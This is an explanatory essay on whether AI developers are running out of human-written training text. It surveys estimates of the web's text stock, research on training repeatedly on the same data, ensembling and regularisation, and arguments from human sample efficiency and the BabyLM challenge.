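OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more", according to a report reposted by Low (2024). He argued that computing power was growing but data was not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and predicted the end of pre-training as developers knew it, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*.

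Sutskever thought that existing data could take AI further, and The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* lists the alternatives he named: AI agents, synthetic data and more computing power at the time a model answers. He expected these to lead eventually to superintelligence. His claim was about one method of training, and he did not support it with an estimate of how much data exists.

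Neema Raphael, the chief data officer of Goldman Sachs, said in 2025 that AI had already run out of training data, but did not expect this to be a massive constraint because companies hold a lot of information that developers have not yet used. This is close to the view that data limits companies more than it limits the technology.

If "data" means what developers can easily download, both statements conflict much less with the estimate that the largest disclosed datasets are a tenth of the stock. Common Crawl has about 130 trillion tokens, and filtering for quality keeps 10% to 40% of them, or 13 to 52 trillion. The datasets for Llama 3 (15 trillion tokens) and V4-Pro (33 trillion) fall within that range. A developer who relied on this archive and used each page once could reasonably say that the text had run out. The rest of the effective stock comes from pages that Common Crawl has not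 collected and from repeated passes through the same text.

Pre-training has continued to improve since Sutskever's talk. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Improvement in the models' overall measured abilities did not speed up as much. Better algorithms, larger models or additional data could explain the faster fall, so it does not refute the claim that fresh public text is scarce. But it is evidence against the idea that the internet's fixed supply of text had already brought pre-training loss close to its minimum.

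### Text outside the public web

One objection to these forecasts is that Common Crawl covers only part of the web. On median estimates, the indexed web has four times as much text as Common Crawl, and the whole web has about 24 times as much. Common Crawl also under-represents sites that require payment or a login, including many newspapers and professional publications. A developer with its own crawlers and the right licences could collect text that Common Crawl lacks.

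There is even more private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and similar platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), and that messaging services such as WhatsApp hold about the same amount. Adding both to a high estimate for the indexed web gives around 3 quadrillion tokens.

They doubt that much of this text will be used for training. Using private messages would gravely violate people's privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also likely to be of lower quality than ordinary web pages, and it belongs to rival companies, so no single developer could easily collect it all. They calculate that even if one did, it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

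The delay is short because demand more than doubles every year in the forecast. Tripling the stock of text delays exhaustion by fifteen months if datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, but by two years and eight months if they grow 1.5-fold, the rate suggested by the few counts disclosed since Llama 3. Large private archives therefore become more useful as a reserve if developers find ways to improve models without constantly adding text.

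Paying people to write more would add little to the total. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. That is about 90 trillion tokens, or two-thirds of the raw text in Common Crawl, and the wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Commissioned writing makes more sense for small collections that teach a particular skill.

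### Web pages written by AI

The estimates above cover text written by people, but a growing part of the web is written with AI. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-writing detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them.

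The share is much higher among new pages, with 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showing such signs. This figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and those pages are not a random sample. The Pew Research Center notes that a separate study using the Internet Archive also found 35% for newly published websites.

The detector labeled about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022 as AI-written, even though AI writing was rare then, so a similar share of the 2026 pages may be mislabeled. It agreed with a more accurate commercial version in 96% of cases, and both showed the same upward trend. It can also label a page as AI-written when a person wrote it and a chatbot heavily revised it.

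AI writing is most common on commercial sites. In the first half of 2026, it appeared on about 9% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and roughly 1% of pages belonging to American universities and government bodies. So some of the sources developers value most are among the least affected.

Removing a tenth of the stock would bring the date of full use forward by only about six weeks at the forecast rate of growth. The effect on new supply is larger. If a third of new pages are partly or wholly written by AI, the web gains less human text than its growth suggests, and sorting new pages takes developers more effort. Some will want to sort them because repeated training on model output can make later models less varied and less accurate. They do not have to sort everything, though, because almost all the text Common Crawl collected between 2008 and the release of ChatGPT came from people.

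## Getting more out of the same text

The estimate of 300 to 400 trillion usable tokens assumes that developers train on each page about four times and otherwise use ordinary methods. Compute is growing much faster than the supply of text, so developers could use the extra compute to train larger models, make more passes over the same text or combine several models. Researchers test these options by training on a small, fixed amount of text with almost unlimited compute, then measuring the loss on text not used in training.

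### Larger models in place of more text

Under the Chinchilla law, a larger model can make up for missing text, but only to a limited extent. In a compute-optimal run, the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty, so the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size penalty. It can therefore reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text, D′, whose data penalty equals that total:

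B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With unlimited parameters, a developer could match a balanced model using about 8.5 times less text, according to the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), or about 7 times less according to the corrected exponents. If the balanced model needed 18 trillion tokens, the developer would still need more than 2 trillion. Most of this saving is impractical. With the 2022 exponents, halving the text takes 2.4 times as many parameters, cutting it to a quarter takes 12 times as many, and cutting it to an eighth takes about 12,000 times as many.

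The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the same calculation in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) and gets "a factor of ~10". He was responding to the suggestion that a model as large as the brain might learn from as little data as a person does. He puts the human advantage at thousands to millions of times, so a factor of ten is far too small to close the gap.

Villalobos and colleagues reached a similar limit, estimating that larger models could substitute for a hundredfold increase in compute. If text grows with the square root of compute, 8.5 times the text corresponds to about 73 times the compute, which is close to their figure. The two results don't confirm each other, because both come from the same formula and share its assumptions that a model sees each token once, that developers keep their usual training settings, and that the penalties for size and text are independent.

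### Repeating the text

In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four epochs were close to lossless for their models and data, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). After that, the gains from further passes shrank quickly. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give the formula that the 2023 study used to describe this:

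D̂ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D̂ is the amount of new text that would be worth as much as all the passes together. The constant R* sets how fast repeated text loses its value. If R* were 15, for example, four passes would be worth 3.7U tokens of new text, and no number of passes could be worth more than 16U.

In this formula, extra passes over the same text can stop helping but can't make the model worse. In practice, a model that trains on the same text too many times starts to memorise it, and its loss on other text rises. Kim, Kotha and colleagues note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) that, before fitting its formula, the 2023 study removed most of the runs in which this happened.

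In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and worked out how much new text would have given each model the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300.

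At those points, five passes over the same text help as much as one pass over three times as much new text, and ten passes help as much as one pass over 5.5 times as much. Villalobos and colleagues allowed a factor of 4 for repetition, which is between these values, so it looks reasonable for dense models trained in the usual way.

The damage from repetition depends on how large the model is relative to its text. Chai and Xiong found that it grows roughly in proportion to (R − 1) × N/U, where R here counts all the epochs, including the first. When they trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, one with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion after about four. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number of epochs on web pages stayed near four at every size.

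The first experiment is the relevant one for a developer that has run out of text. If it trains larger models on the same dataset, each new generation could make fewer useful passes over the text than the last under ordinary training.

How much repetition a model can tolerate also depends on the type of text. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on each of seven sources and found that it tolerated the least repetition on code. By 16 epochs, the loss on code had risen well above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen at all. Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row also did much more harm than going through the whole dataset before starting again.

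### Training methods that reduce memorisation

Regularization means changing training to discourage memorization. A common form is weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every step, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, a value they chose for training on fresh text.

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay, loss eventually rose as they added epochs or parameters, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew.

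Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models on between 50 million and 6 billion unique tokens and found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty for overfitting by about 70%. It also changed the best use of compute. With 250 million tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the best plan under their formula was to train a 3-billion-parameter model for two epochs with weak weight decay, but a 1-billion-parameter model for six epochs with strong weight decay. The second plan lowered the loss from 3.14 to 3.01. Strong weight decay made models worse when they were trained on each token only once, which helps explain why it had not been standard practice.

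Smaller batches also help. A batch is the set of examples processed before each adjustment to the model, and a smaller one makes the adjustments noisier. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens and found that cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 64 reduced its best loss from 3.12 to 2.98. The model also kept improving for 20 passes through the data instead of eight. Rearranging the documents into new sequences on every pass, together with changes to how the model stores its vocabulary, lowered the loss to 2.95 and extended the improvement to 32 passes.

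Chai and Xiong trained models of 1 and 2 billion parameters on a billion tokens without weight decay, and these reached their lowest loss after only about four epochs. The two studies used different text and settings, so the comparison is rough, but an eightfold difference suggests that the number of useful passes depends heavily on the training method. It also suggests that the early finding about four epochs was not a fixed limit.

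### Combining several models

Developers can also train several models on the same text and average their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model starts from different random parameters and sees the text in a different order, so each learns somewhat different patterns. Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three models, each with 300 million parameters, reached a lower loss than their estimate for a single, infinitely large model. Models in a large ensemble worked best when trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than a model used alone, apparently because averaging cancels some of their overfitting.

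The table shows their results for 200 million tokens. The second column gives extrapolations to an infinitely large model or ensemble. The last two columns show how much text the standard method would need to match each result, as a multiple of 200 million tokens.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Equivalent text, extrapolated | Equivalent text, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with repetition | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
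| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The measured results come from one model with 1.4 billion parameters and an ensemble of five such models. They are more reliable than the extrapolated results because they don't require extrapolating to infinitely large models or ensembles. But both columns rely on a curve fitted to the standard method's results to convert loss into an equivalent amount of text. The standard method already repeats its text, so the factors are gains beyond the ordinary benefit of repetition.

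An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to run as one of its members, but developers can avoid most of that increase through distillation. Kim and colleagues trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight models of the same size. The best single model had a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble had a loss of 3.32. The new model reached 3.36, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement while needing an eighth of the compute to run.

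They also report a much larger saving for an already pre-trained model. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text beat a single model trained on 73 billion, averaging 40.6% against 39.2% on three sets of mathematics problems. However, the single model used another team's settings, which were far from ideal. On the same 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so part of the apparent saving in text comes from better tuning.

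Q Labs runs a benchmark for this kind of work in which contestants train on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much text. The ensemble had 18 billion parameters in total, about 3,600 times the 5 million that the Chinchilla rule would assign to 100 million tokens.

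Ensembling also has a limit. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) analysed a simplified mathematical model and divided an ensemble's error into two parts. One part differs between the members and shrinks in proportion to their number. The other comes partly from the text they share, so adding members cannot reduce it. In the paper's experiments with real language models on 100 million tokens, an ensemble of four beat a single model of twice the width by 0.16, a large gain for the same training compute.

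### Diffusion models and masked text

Diffusion language models learn by filling in tokens hidden at random, whereas ordinary language models learn by predicting the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model keeps seeing the same sentence in new forms, as *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains. In 2025 two research teams reported that diffusion models beat ordinary ones when both trained repeatedly on the same text. The result suggested that ordinary language models might be wasting much of their data.

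Xu and colleagues found that most of the difference came from weak regularization. They trained both types on 100 million tokens, first with the usual weight decay and then with a much higher value.

| Parameters | Ordinary, usual decay | Diffusion, usual decay | Ordinary, strong decay | Diffusion, strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| 257 million | 3.88 | 3.60 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
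| 664 million | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.37 | 3.39 |

The diffusion models led by 0.14 to 0.30 in loss with the usual weight decay and had no lead with the higher one. This doesn't show that ordinary models are better, because the loss of a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true error, and Xu and colleagues had tuned the higher weight decay for ordinary models. The diffusion models did tolerate far more repetition. With the usual weight decay, the one with 257 million parameters reached its lowest loss at epoch 483, while the ordinary model of that size did best with eight epochs.

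Xu and colleagues then added random masking to ordinary training. The model predicts the next token twice, once from the original text and once from a copy with some tokens hidden, and part of the second error is added to the first. Hiding tokens makes it harder for the model to recognise a memorised passage and continue it. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 million tokens, this lowered the average loss from 3.347 to 3.317.

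Masking is estimated to help as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text for datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens, but only 1.06 times as much for 100 million. The largest gain on a test of ability was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing would score about 50%, so this is weak evidence of better understanding. Masking seems to add modestly to the effect of strong weight decay, which accounts for most of the improvement.

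### How model size and text interact

The same experiments contradict an assumption of the Chinchilla law. The law adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited text, so the same cut in text should raise the loss equally for small and large models. Xu and colleagues trained five sizes of model on four amounts of text and found that cutting the text raised the loss more for larger models. A small model cannot learn everything in 400 million tokens, so it is hurt less by a cut to 100 million than a large model that could have learned more from the rest.

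They propose a formula called SoftQ, which combines the two shortages before converting them into loss:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The exponent α sets how fast loss falls as the model and its text grow, and ρ sets how sharply the main limit shifts between model size and amount of text. When one of the two terms in the brackets is much larger than the other, it largely determines the result, so reducing the smaller one has little effect. In the fitted formula, cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million raises the loss by about 0.26 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.44 for one with 1.4 billion. A Chinchilla law fitted to the same runs predicts an increase of 0.35 for both.

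SoftQ and the Chinchilla law each have five adjustable constants. Xu and colleagues fitted both formulas to the three smaller amounts of text, then used them to predict the losses at 400 million tokens. The typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ and 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. SoftQ also fitted the earlier results of Kim and colleagues better.

This weakens the calculation that gave a factor of 8.5, which relied on separate penalties. We can repeat it with SoftQ, starting from the best model size for a fixed product of parameters and unique tokens. Unlimited parameters then reduce the text needed by a factor of only about 2.5 with the constants from Xu and colleagues' runs, and 1.7 with constants fitted to Kim and colleagues' runs. So larger models may be an even poorer substitute for text than Patel's argument assumes.

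However, the calculation holds the training method fixed and changes only the size of the model, so it doesn't limit what other methods can achieve. Weight decay, ensembling and masking change how much a model learns from the same text, which alters the constants in the formula. Kim and colleagues' factor of 3.75 and the tenfold saving in the Slowrun benchmark come mostly from such changes, and the Chinchilla law doesn't rule out larger gains.

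### From millions of tokens to trillions

V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, over 80,000 times as many as in the largest dataset in Xu and colleagues' experiments and 5,500 times as many as in the largest in Lovelace and colleagues'. Small experiments can show that a method works and why, but they are much less informative about how much it would improve a leading model.

Two findings give some reason to expect the gains to carry over to larger models. Kim and colleagues repeated their comparison on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the estimated saving stayed above fivefold each time. Chai and Xiong's results also suggest that the ratio of parameters to text matters more than the amount of either. If so, experiments on a small model that is short of text can indicate how a large model with the same ratio would behave.

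Extrapolating the formulas themselves is much less reliable. For an infinitely large model trained on 18 trillion tokens, SoftQ predicts a loss of about 1.0 when fitted to Xu and colleagues' runs and about 2.45 when fitted to Kim and colleagues' runs. Both teams drew their text from the same web collection, so most of the difference comes from extrapolating far beyond the data.

It is also uncertain how well these results apply to sparse models, since nearly all of the experiments used dense ones. At V4-Pro's ratio of training tokens to parameters, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that repeated text loses half its value at about 13 epochs if only the active parameters count, and at between five and six if all of them do. Experiments on dense models can't determine which count is right, because all of a dense model's parameters are active.

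Compute is a more immediate problem. If each of the five models in Kim and colleagues' best measured ensemble made 16 passes over the data, as their tuning rule implies, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP to train, around 11,000 times what the Chinchilla rule gives for 200 million tokens. At the same multiple, training an ensemble on 100 trillion tokens, roughly the good text on the indexed web, would take about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. That is over 60,000 times the compute used for Grok 4, an increase that would take about seven years if training compute grew fivefold a year. Developers could get part of the benefit with much less compute.

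Training can take too long even when there is enough compute. Min extrapolated the results on small batches to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, and estimated that it would keep improving for about 214 epochs. This would take around 9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than twice the compute used for Grok 4. But each adjustment to the model can start only after the previous one is finished, so training would take 22.6 years on 6,144 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Larger batches would let more chips work at once, but some of the gain would be lost. Min describes the numbers as illustrative because they are so far beyond the sizes tested.

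A company that has used all the text it can get can use these methods to make up for part of a data shortage with more chips and time, but they add no knowledge that the text lacks. If the measured factor of 3.75 held at full scale, it would postpone the shortage by about 18 months with datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, or by a little over three years with 1.5-fold growth. A single model with strong weight decay, with its factor of 2.09, would take about a tenth as much compute and postpone the shortage by ten months at the faster rate or 22 months at the slower one.

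## Human learners as evidence that less data is enough

The methods in the last section cut the text a model needs by a factor of two to ten. People seem to manage with thousands of times less. Researchers call this ability to reach a given level of skill from little data sample efficiency, and they often cite human learners as proof that AI could have much more of it. The argument has four premises:

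1. A person reaches general competence on about 200 million words.
2. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.
3. Nothing else that people receive, from their genes or their senses, makes up the difference.
4. The brain is a physical learning system, so at least one method of learning works with as little data as a person gets.

If all four are true, the need for trillions of tokens comes from today's algorithms and not from learning itself.

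The numbers come from *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where Patel estimates that people hear and see about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that gives

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 165,000 times the human figure of 200 million words. Patel's figure of nearly a millionfold fits a model trained on 200 trillion tokens. A person taking in 2,000 words an hour would need more than two million years to get through V4-Pro's training text. Learning basic language takes fewer than 200 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies in which, by the age of five and after hearing about 50 million words, children process sentences much as adults do.

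The comparison is imperfect because a leading model knows far more facts, in more fields and languages, than any person. Some of the extra text therefore goes toward breadth, and a model with the knowledge of one educated adult might need much less. Models also outperform people at the task they train on. According to the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, they were already better than humans at predicting the next token in 2022.

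### Learning to drive

Driving is a popular example because it is a single skill that people and machines both learn. Patel notes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, and Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million on public roads. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total is about 333 million hours, or 17 million times the teenager's practice.

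That ratio ignores the 16 years the teenager has spent learning how objects move and how people behave. Patel allows for those years and still puts the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's mileage amounts to about 3,600 times as many hours, but Waymo's to only about 70 times as many. Mileage is also a rough guide to training data, since companies don't have to train on every mile and Waymo adds billions of simulated ones. Driving is therefore weaker evidence of a huge gap than language is.

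Part of the remaining difference may come from hardware. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that Tesla's current in-car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is very uncertain, the car's network is almost 5,000 times smaller than the brain's and needs more data to compensate.

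In a reply to the post, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued that the brain would still be ahead of existing algorithms if both had the same experience. He said no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's author agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gave 60% odds that a much larger version of an existing system, EfficientZero V2, could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving experience.

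EfficientZero V2 learns to play video games by building an internal model of each game and using it to plan. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games. Byrnes objects to calling such systems as efficient as people, because practice inside a learned model should also count. AlphaZero, a program for chess and similar games, played 40 million games against itself, and Byrnes would count them all even if most had taken place inside such a model. The objection is fair as a comparison of brains and machines, but a developer who has plenty of compute and too little data only needs to save on real examples.

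### Whether evolution did the pre-training

Many people object that the brain is not a blank network at birth. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that programs such as GPT-3 lack a genome shaped by millions of years of evolution. On this view, a child's 200 million words are closer to fine-tuning than to pre-training.

People bring strong expectations to new tasks. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game and then disguised its ladders, monsters and other objects. Masking the main visual cues all at once raised the time people took to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. The experiment shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but not how much of it players inherited and how much they learned in childhood.

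Patel replies that the genome is too small to store a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but a commenter on *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* points out that each of its 3.1 billion base pairs carries two bits, which comes to about 0.8 gigabytes. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 800 gigabytes at four bits each, a thousand times the size of the genome. The commenter estimates that the brain's connections hold about 100,000 gigabytes. If that is right, at least 99.999% of that information must come from the environment or arise as the brain develops.

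A short description can produce a complicated structure. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* argues that genes can rely on the environment for the details. If parents reliably show their children pictures of bears, for example, genes need not describe a bear. A discussion of *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* makes a similar point about software, where the code that trains a model usually contains much less information than the trained model. Both points are compatible with Patel's view that evolution found good settings and good loss functions (the errors that the brain learns to reduce), while most learning happens within each lifetime.

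If that is right, evolution mainly contributed a learning algorithm. Developers would have to find something comparable only once, and could then use it to train any number of models on modest amounts of data. The search could still be very hard. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, although it was wasteful, getting little information from each life beyond how many offspring survived.

Patel adds that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each new skill even after pre-training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. This describes training well, but models can also learn from material in their prompt. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once. However, models need a lot of text to acquire this ability, called in-context learning. *Findings of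 the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the circuits behind it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than ten times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

### Whether the senses supply the missing data

Children also see, hear and touch the world, so counting only words leaves out most of what they take in. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, made this case in 2024 by estimating how much data a child receives through sight. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours a child is awake in the first four years. The result is about 1,150 terabytes, or 57 times the 20 terabytes in a training set of 10 trillion tokens.

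*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects several of these figures. Measurements of guinea pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes, and the two eyes see largely the same scene. With these corrections, a child would have received about 300 terabytes through the eyes by the age of 12. That is still 15 times the post's figure for 40 trillion tokens of text, which is 20 terabytes at about 4 bits of information per token.

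Patel's total is very different: tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood from all the senses together. The disagreement comes mostly from how each side converts sight into tokens. At the rate Villalobos and colleagues used for video, about 30 tokens a second, 12 years of sight come to about 6 billion tokens. At 4 bits per token, the corrected retinal estimate comes to 600 trillion. The two conversions differ by a factor of 100,000, nearly as large as the gap they are supposed to explain. Raw volume is therefore weak evidence either way, because nobody knows how much of the visual stream helps a child to reason or use language.

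People who lack a sense provide better evidence. Patel and Byrnes both observe that people born blind are as intelligent as everyone else, except at tasks that depend directly on sight. Byrnes thinks vision makes up more than 99% of the information the senses send to the brain, though he had not checked the figure. If so, a blind child gets at most about 3 terabytes by age 12, roughly a seventh of the information in the text corpus. The child still learns to speak and reason, so the volume of visual data can't be what makes people efficient learners.

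Blind children still touch things, move around and test what happens, so their example does not show that words alone are enough. Patel's further claim that deaf people manage on far fewer than 200 million words is weaker, because sign languages are full languages and a deaf child whose family signs may receive as much language as a hearing child.

Adding images has not yet made small language models learn language better. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop*, models trained on images and text did worse on language tests than models trained on text alone. But captioned still images are a poor substitute for a child's experience, so this result is more informative about current training methods than about whether the senses help children learn language.

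### Whether a bigger network would be enough

The brain has many more synapses than today's models have parameters. But under the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much text as today's models, so the brain must differ from them in more than size.

Experiments on small amounts of text support this. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained ordinary models with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words. On the smallest datasets, the largest models fitted the training text better but did worse on some tests. With 50 million words or more, larger models still did better on a test of knowledge about concepts, so the best size depends on both the skill tested and the amount of text.

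They then tried adding computation without adding many parameters, by passing each token through the same layer up to 32 times. The best version, with 16 passes and 28 million parameters, averaged 46.2 on three tests after training on 10 million words, against 45.1 for the best ordinary model. The improvement is modest, but it came from changing how the network uses its parameters, which the Chinchilla law does not account for.

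### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, is the most direct test of how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Contestants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers estimate that a child has heard roughly 100 million words by the age of 13. In February, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth edition, which added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

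The best-known test in the challenge, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model they reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. Charpentier and colleagues report that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but did worse than both the Llama model and people on a broader set of language tasks.

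Much of everyday grammar can therefore be learned from as many words as a child might hear. Rarer constructions are harder, and a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, a test designed around them. Models barely beat chance at forming questions, and increasing the training data from 10 million words to 50 million did not help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently high scores still take "inhuman amounts of data", though they stress that this does not prove that a learner without built-in grammar is impossible.

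The contestants also have some advantages over a child. They can go through their text up to ten times, and the first two editions set no limit. They can also choose richer material. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was child-directed speech, and the rest included educational web pages and text written by a model. Bazin and colleagues found that more child-directed speech did not consistently help, which suggests that these models learn differently from children.

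The 2026 results show no breakthrough. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) records the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track as it stood on 8 September. The top model averaged 42.25 across nine measures, only 0.45 more than the best entry from another team. The table shows the range of scores among the ten leading models the paper compares.

| Test | Range of scores | Score from guessing |
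|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 67–73% | 50% |
| Entity Tracking (where objects are after several moves) | 17–29% | 20% in the 2025 version |
| GlobalPIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 36–41% | 37.5% |

These BLiMP scores are lower than GPT-BERT's 81%, perhaps partly because GPT-BERT won in 2024, before the limit on repetition took effect. In the new multilingual track, the best English BLiMP score at the time of *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) was 80.75%.

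Small academic teams do most of the work in BabyLM, and Gülbahar and colleagues note that a competitive model for the 10-million-word track can train in minutes on a single chip. A large company might do much better with the same text. But Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between compute and scores in the main text tracks in 2025, so more chips would probably not be enough without better methods.

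### What the human example proves

People become generally competent after a few hundred million words, though they also have a body, at least some working senses and an inherited learning system. This is strong evidence that learning does not inherently require trillions of tokens. But data may still limit AI progress as a whole, not only the companies that train models, because nobody has yet found an algorithm that learns from so little text.

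Nobody has a good way to predict when someone will find a learning method that needs less data. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates this using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a given time will probably last as long again. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the essay gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which it dates to 2010, it gives a 50% chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within five. The rule uses only the age of the last breakthrough, and the next one might have little to do with sample efficiency.

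An algorithm that needed little data could still need a lot of compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train human-level AI from scratch. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the requirement at least a thousand times higher, because most known ways to learn more from each example use more compute.

For many jobs, developers may not need an algorithm that learns from as little data as a person does. Patel points out that a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so very wasteful training can still be profitable. This works when the company can find or make plenty of examples. Human-like efficiency is most valuable in work that often involves new problems with few precedents.

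### Whether AI research could find a better algorithm

Forethought expects AI systems to discover for themselves how to learn from less data. In its scenario, AI first becomes good enough to take over AI research, using today's data-hungry methods. Large numbers of these AI systems then work inside a data centre on learning algorithms that need no more examples than people do. AI learns most other jobs only after that, so developers never have to collect millions of examples of each one.

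Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer well between fields, even though trained networks transfer badly, so an algorithm developed on coding and mathematics could also work in a hospital or a factory. The AlphaZero algorithm can learn either chess or Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Engineers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna but also works for physics. Developers could check for transfer as they went, for instance by testing whether a method that learns coding efficiently can also learn a complicated online game or specialist accounting software.

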